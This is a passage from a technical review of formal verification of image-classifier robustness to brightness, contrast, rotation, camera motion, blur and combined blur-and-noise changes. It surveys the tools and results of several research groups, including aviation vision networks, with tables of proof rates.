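Noise and brightness changes of the same size had very different effects. Among the 1,097 images whose analysis finished in time, 1,073 were robust to brightness changes of up to 0.1, but only 14 were provably robust to noise of up to 0.1, and Marabou found failures for 829. When the brightness range was widened to ±0.5, 958 images were still robust. This last figure probably overstates the network's robustness because the encoding, like the 2018 one, does not clip pixels at white.

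Elboher and colleagues tested changes in contrast by multiplying each pixel's distance from an average grey by a factor. The network was robust to any factor from 0.5 to 1.5 on 839 images, which make up 73% of the images it labelled correctly and 63% of the whole test set. The 63% figure is a fairer measure of how often the network is both right and stable. According to the footnotes, Airbus will not use this network in its products as it stands.

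### From a stable answer to a safe landing

A proof by Venus that a runway picture keeps all 16 points under a range of brightness makes a landing safer only if the picture resembles what the aircraft will encounter. Twenty pictures are too few to show that. Even if all 20 pass, up to 14% of the pictures in the collection could still fail, at the 95% confidence level, and the collection may lack the weather or worn paint of a particular airport.

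The network's original answer also has to be right, but the specifications do not check this. A network that wrongly put all 16 points on a taxiway, and left them there when the light changed, would pass every test. The 2021 study avoided this problem by selecting correctly labelled images, but the 2023 paper mentions no such selection.

Kouvaros and colleagues note that Perspective-n-Point, which computes the pose, is sensitive to misplaced points. They expect the failures they found to cause errors in use, but do not calculate how large those errors would be. Two pictures failed at a brightness change of 0.0005, an eighth of a grey level. Perhaps two neighbouring pixels in a heatmap had almost equal values, and the change reversed which was larger. A point that moves by one pixel fails the specification, just as one that jumps across the image does. Even a one-pixel move could matter, because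 a heatmap pixel represents roughly 36 × 28 pixels of the original photograph.

An aircraft also lands over many frames, and its own movements change what the camera sees next. Proofs about single frames don't cover this feedback loop, and they can also be stricter than necessary. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, point out that the physical world changes smoothly, so a whole system may tolerate an occasional wrong answer.

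Kouvaros and colleagues argue more modestly that their counterexamples show engineers weaknesses they can fix before deployment, and that lighter checks could monitor the network in flight where proofs take too long, though neither Boeing study built such a monitor. Finding weaknesses before deployment is useful, but it does not require a complete verifier. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tested an Airbus network that predicts stress in aircraft parts. A simple search found all 442 unstable cases among 1,000 in about 11 seconds. A fast incomplete method then proved 554 of the rest stable, leaving four for a complete verifier modelled on Venus. The whole sequence took 17 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for the complete verifier alone. That network is small and takes no images, so the proportions may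 differ elsewhere, but using the complete verifier last looks sensible.

### Checking vision and control together

Hsieh and colleagues analyzed the control loop directly for a simulated lane-keeping car and farm robot. They replaced the vision network with a simple model that gives a range of possible errors around the true position. They then proved that the controller keeps the vehicle safe whenever the network's output falls within that range. Measured agreement between the network and the model exceeded 90% in some conditions but was poor in others, so the proof only partly covers the network.

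In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated bounds on the probability of a collision for a car with automatic emergency braking. The car used the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. In 500 test runs that began 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second, it crashed 330 times, which is far too often for use on a road. The calculated bounds contained the observed crash rate in every configuration they tried, though their theorem holds with high probability, not with certainty.

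*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on the states that simpler systems can reach when their controllers work from images. Its examples are three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved in the direction that Kouvaros and Lomuscio expected. According to Ducoffe and colleagues, its guidance on machine learning recommends formal methods as a means of compliance (an accepted way to show that a product meets the rules) and lists local stability among the properties to check. Elboher and colleagues add that EASA considers today's tools limited in the size of network they can handle and the properties they can express, and wants more general guarantees of stability. Proofs for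 20 separate images are a small step towards such guarantees.

Road vehicles have separate guidance, including ISO/PAS 8800 on the safety of AI. The Imperial group's claim about cars remains largely untested. The networks it checked in these studies recognise digits, identify obstacles near an aircraft, find runways or classify everyday photographs. The closest to a driving system is TinyYOLO, a cut-down general-purpose object detector. In Kouvaros and colleagues' 2025 tests, it passed all 72 checks for brightness changes of up to 0.001.

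## 2019 to 2026: rotation, blur and combined distortions

The Boeing tests covered noise, brightness and contrast, but a camera on an aircraft or a car also tilts, turns and shakes. In 2018, Kouvaros and Lomuscio handled movement with a list of whole-pixel shifts, plus a layer of noise for positions between pixels. Rotation moves almost every pixel to such a position, so it needed a different method.

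### Why rotation is harder than brightness

When an image brightens by ν, each pixel value p becomes p + ν, which is linear in ν. To rotate an image, a program finds the point in the original that would land on each pixel of the new image. This point usually lies between pixels, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, which blends the four surrounding pixels and gives the nearest the most weight. A pixel ten places from the centre moves by about 0.17 of a pixel per degree, and pixels further out move more, so each value follows its own curve as the angle grows. The curve has a kink wherever the point crosses into a new group of four pixels.

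A row of three pixels with values 0, 1 and 0 shows the same thing for a shift. If the row moves by t pixels, where t is between −1 and 1, the middle value becomes 1 − |t|. This value rises in a straight line to 1 at t = 0 and then falls, so no single linear formula describes it over the whole range.

In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) argue that testing a network on a list of angles cannot prove it robust to rotation. Even if the label stays the same at a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees, some angle between 30 and 30.00009 degrees might still change it. This is true if pixel values can be any real number, but not for the rounded values that Pei and colleagues used.

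### Enclosing the curve between lines

Verifiers work with linear constraints, so researchers enclose each pixel's curve between straight lines and have the verifier consider every value between them. A tighter over-approximation makes a proof more likely. For 1 − |t|, with t between −1 and 1, the best single lower line is flat at 0, and no single upper line is better than the flat line at 1. Together they enclose an area of 2, the same as if the pixel could take any value from 0 to 1 regardless of t. With two upper lines, 1 + t and 1 − t, the region shrinks to a triangle of area 1.

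In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced DeepG, which bounds each pixel's value with one lower and one upper line. Because all the lines depend on the same angle, they preserve some of the relationship between pixels that is lost in a noise bound.

Mohapatra and colleagues built Semantify-NN, which expresses rotation and changes of hue, saturation and lightness as extra network layers in front of the classifier, much as Kouvaros and Lomuscio had done for brightness. An ordinary noise verifier can then check the combined network, with the "noise" applied to the angle or the hue. This certified ranges about 100 to 1,000 times larger than converting the same changes into pixel noise. For rotation, however, the verifier has to approximate each operation separately, including the sine and cosine, whereas DeepG approximates the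 whole transformation in one step. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified geometric robustness* that approximating each operation separately often gives loose bounds.

### The 2024 method

Batten, Zheng and colleagues, including Kouvaros and Lomuscio, extended DeepG in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024). Their method builds each bound on a pixel's value from several linear pieces instead of a single line. Their experiments used two pieces per bound.

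1. Pick sample values of the angle or shift and calculate the exact pixel value at each.
2. Fit one line above the samples and one below, as close to them on average as possible.
3. Split the range at the sample furthest from the opposite line, which is usually a peak or a dip, and fit a new line for each part. Each new line has to stay on its own side of all the samples, including those in the other part.
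4. Work out how far the true curve could cross the lines between samples, and move the lines outwards by that amount.

Each line is valid over the whole range, so the solver can apply both at once without a binary variable to choose between them.

The fourth step makes the fitted line a proven bound. For example, if 1 − |t| is sampled at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, the values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The best single upper line is flat at 0.5, but the true curve reaches 1 between the samples. The method bounds such errors with a Lipschitz constant, a proven limit on how fast a function can change, which here is 1 per pixel of shift. Every point between −0.5 and 0.5 is within 0.5 of a sample, so the curve can rise at most 0.5 above the line, and raising the line to 1 guarantees that the curve never exceeds it.

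Over a wide interval this limit can be far too high. The program therefore halves the interval, takes more samples and discards any part that cannot contain the worst crossing. It stops when the limit is within a chosen error ε of the worst crossing it has found. The algorithm as printed returns that crossing, which may be too small by up to ε, so a sound bound has to add ε. Durand and colleagues add it explicitly in their later version.

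Batten and colleagues passed the bounds to Venus and compared one-line and two-line bounds on 50 MNIST digits, allowing 30 minutes per digit. The CONV network has two convolutional layers.

| Network | Change | Verified with one line | Verified with two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV | Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% |
| CONV | Shearing, 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| CONV | Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| CONV | Shift, 0.15 | 0% | 32% |
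| Six fully connected layers | Rotation, 15° | 0% | 2% |
| Two fully connected layers | Rotation, 5° | 26% | 28% |

The gain on CONV was large, though Venus still left 52% of the rotation cases undecided. On the two-layer network, the permitted changes were so small that the pixel curves were nearly straight, so a second line added little.

The paper also counts images with a "valid" counterexample, but these counts may be unreliable. On the two-layer network with shearing, Venus reported counterexamples for 80% of the images when it used one line, yet proved 26% robust when it used two. If both runs used the same 50 images, Venus proved at least three images robust for which it had also reported a counterexample. The most likely explanation is that some of the counterexamples were points inside the loose bounds that no shearing could produce.

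A second comparison used DeepG's benchmarks. For combined rotation and shearing on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, DeepG had certified 54.2% of the images. Venus certified 65.0% with one line per bound and 66.0% with two, so only one of the 11.8 percentage points gained came from the new bounds. Batten and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gain came from the verifier, and point out that each problem covered only a small range.

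They also describe two earlier treatments of geometric change as loose. One is the 2018 paper by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, which they say encloses the images in an L∞ noise ball. That description fits its noise layer for in-between positions, but not its list of whole-pixel shifts, which was exact.

### Cutting the range into pieces

Another way to tighten the bounds is to split the range and verify each piece separately. If we split the range of 1 − |t| at 0, the curve is a straight line in each half, so even single-line bounds fit it exactly. Batten and colleagues preferred two-piece bounds because splitting requires running the verifier once per piece, which takes a lot of computation with a solver like the one in Venus.

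Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, made those runs fast. They kept DeepG's single lines but replaced its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. They tested 100 MNIST digits, rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, and cut the range into one-degree pieces. The network labelled 98 of the digits correctly, and they certified all 98 in 0.4 seconds per digit. DeepG took 211 seconds for the same result. Batten and colleagues had reported 92.9% in 28.3 seconds, using wider pieces. Cohen and colleagues certified only 87.8% when they matched that setting with six-degree pieces, so Batten and colleagues' two lines do help when the pieces are wide. The times are not directly comparable, because Cohen and colleagues could not run Batten and colleagues' 2024 program and took its figures from the paper,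 which reported runs on an ordinary processor.

Their method also worked on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 labels. It certified 18 of the first 100 images for rotations of up to five degrees either way, on a network that labels 59 of them correctly.

The Imperial group scaled verification further but gave up some certainty. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) presents H²V, a method that uses a space-filling curve to turn a problem with several parameters, such as an angle and a scale, into a search along one line. A Hölder constant, a looser relative of the Lipschitz constant, limits how much the value being checked can change between samples. H²V estimates this constant during the search, so it can miss a failure if the estimate is too low. For example, 1 − |t| has the same value at t = −0.5 and t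 = 0.5, so those two samples would suggest that it does not change.

Zhang and colleagues identified conditions under which H²V is sound, and found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks that did not meet those conditions. They applied it to networks as large as ResNet152, vision transformers and video classifiers. They call this "validation", and Cohen and colleagues classify it as unsound.

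### A camera that moves in three dimensions

Rotating a flat picture does not reproduce the change in perspective that comes from turning a camera. Durand and colleagues dealt with this in a paper for CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. The two lead authors work at Joby Aviation, which develops electric aircraft, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio give Safe Intelligence as their affiliation.

For a flat surface such as a road sign or a runway, a formula called a homography links the views from two camera positions. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the new pixel in column u comes from column

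u₀ = c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − c) sin ψ),

where c is the middle column and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100 and a turn of 10 degrees, the middle pixel comes from a point 17.6 columns away, while a pixel 50 columns to the right of the middle comes from 24.2 columns away. Shifts, rotations and shearing cannot stretch a picture unevenly like this. The division is also a new difficulty, because the formula breaks down where the denominator reaches zero and no Lipschitz constant exists there.

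Durand and colleagues extended the 2024 method to these curves, made it up to 89% faster and tightened its bounds by up to 7%. They found that standard benchmark networks and a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible were vulnerable to camera motion. The method assumes that the scene is mostly flat and that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves. These assumptions suit a runway seen from the air but not a street with parked cars and pedestrians.

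### Blur and sharpening

Blur turns out to be easier than rotation. A blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the weights form a small grid, or kernel, like the filters in a CNN. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, let the kernel change gradually from one that leaves the image alone, at strength z = 0, to full blur at z = 1. For camera shake along a diagonal, the 3 × 3 kernel gives the centre pixel a weight of 1 − 2z/3 and its two neighbours on the diagonal z/3 each. If the pixels along the diagonal are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the new centre value is

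0.8(1 − 2z/3) + (0.2 + 0.5)z/3 = 0.8 − 0.3z.

The original pixels are known, so every new pixel is linear in z. Brückner and Lomuscio can therefore put the blur in front of the network as an exact linear layer with one unknown, so they don't need to bound a curve. Venus can split the range of z wherever the network itself makes verification difficult.

The experiments covered three fully connected MNIST networks, with 45 problems in total, and ResNet18 on 50 CIFAR10 images. The table gives the number of cases that Venus proved robust.

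| Change | Kernel size | Strength up to | MNIST (of 45) | ResNet18 (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur (equal weights) | 3 | 0.2 | 45 | 46 |
| Box blur | 3 | 1.0 | 44 | 32 |
| Box blur | 9 | 0.2 | 44 | 46 |
| Box blur | 9 | 1.0 | 9 | 10 |
| Sharpening | 9 | 1.0 | 43 | 40 |
| Camera shake, 0° | 9 | 1.0 | 26 | 19 |
| Camera shake, 45° | 9 | 1.0 | 16 | 17 |
| Camera shake, 90° | 9 | 1.0 | 36 | 17 |
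| Camera shake, 135° | 9 | 1.0 | 13 | 21 |

Venus found a counterexample in every remaining case and never timed out on these networks. Checking an image on ResNet18 took roughly one to five minutes on average. Venus had timed out far more often on ResNet18 in the 2025 brightness tests, although brightness also involves only one unknown. Splitting the range of z may explain the difference.

On MNIST, 36 cases remained robust under shake at 90 degrees, but only 13 did at 135 degrees. Ordinary accuracy figures would not show this weakness. An engineer could respond by adding more diagonal blur to the training images.

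Brückner and Lomuscio compared their method with an earlier one by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022), which lets each pixel independently take any value between the smallest and largest in its neighbourhood. In the diagonal example, the centre could then be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. This baseline proved nothing on any of four sets of networks, even with the smallest kernel. Its task was much harder, since a proof would have covered every blur of that size. The new method covers one kernel per run, and its intermediate strengths only roughly model a shorter shake. At z = 0.5, the image is an even mixture of the sharp picture and the fully blurred one.

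### Uneven light and changes without a formula

In *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021) extended the group's work to bias fields, which are smooth variations in lighting across an image. They again encoded these changes as a layer in front of the network.

In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023), Hanspal and Lomuscio used a generative model for changes that nobody can write as a formula, such as a different pose or added glasses. The model learns from data to represent images as points in a space where nearby points represent similar images, and the verifier checks a line or region in that space. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that the region is not guaranteed to contain every variation of the intended kind, so a proof covers only what the model has learned.

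### Blur and noise together

A camera on a moving car may shake and record noise in the same frame, but the methods above mostly check one kind of change at a time. Separate proofs do not cover the combination. The two-pixel toy network keeps label A for the image (0.2, 0.6) at every contrast from 1 to 1.3, and also under noise of up to 0.05. Raising the contrast to 1.3 gives (0.26, 0.78), and noise of 0.05 can then produce (0.21, 0.83). The network labels this image B, which scores 0.12 against A's 0.05. Both proofs are still correct, because neither covers this image.

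In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026), Duong, Nguyen and colleagues tested such combinations on five networks with a tool called VeriDou. The tool lets each weight in the blur kernel vary separately, then adds independent noise of up to 0.04 per pixel. The table shows their results for 300 cases of horizontal camera shake, with 30 seconds for each. "Narrow blur" is the kind that Brückner and Lomuscio used.

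| Permitted change | Robust | Not robust | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow blur | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| General blur | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| General blur, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| General blur, noise on every pixel | 50 | 206 | 44 |

With the verifier αβ-CROWN, the proportion of cases with a proof fell from 56.3% to 16.7%. For narrow blur, 131 cases lacked a proof, so at least 75 of the 206 failures occurred in cases that αβ-CROWN had certified for narrow blur. Duong and colleagues also ran VeriDou with Venus, which followed the same pattern but timed out more often, on 124 of the 300 narrow-blur cases.

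General blur also covers directions that narrow blur misses. Between 0 and 30 degrees, narrow blur in these tests could only mix the kernels for 0, 15 and 30 degrees, but a real camera can shake at 10 degrees. Duong and colleagues prove that general blur includes every narrow blur, assuming the permitted intervals for the weights are wide enough.

The larger set also contains changes that are not blur. The weights of a blur kernel normally add up to 1, which preserves the image's brightness, but the definition in VeriDou does not require this. In one example, eleven weights each range from 0 to 1/5, so their total can range from 0, which makes the image black, to 2.2, which more than doubles its brightness. A network that fails somewhere in this set may have failed because of a change in brightness or a pattern of weights that no shaking camera would produce.

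Duong and colleagues checked how closely the failing images resembled the originals. Most scored around 0.8 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, so many of them are probably not absurd. Researchers could find out how many are possible in use by measuring a particular camera's blur and noise, then limiting the kernel weights and the noise to match.
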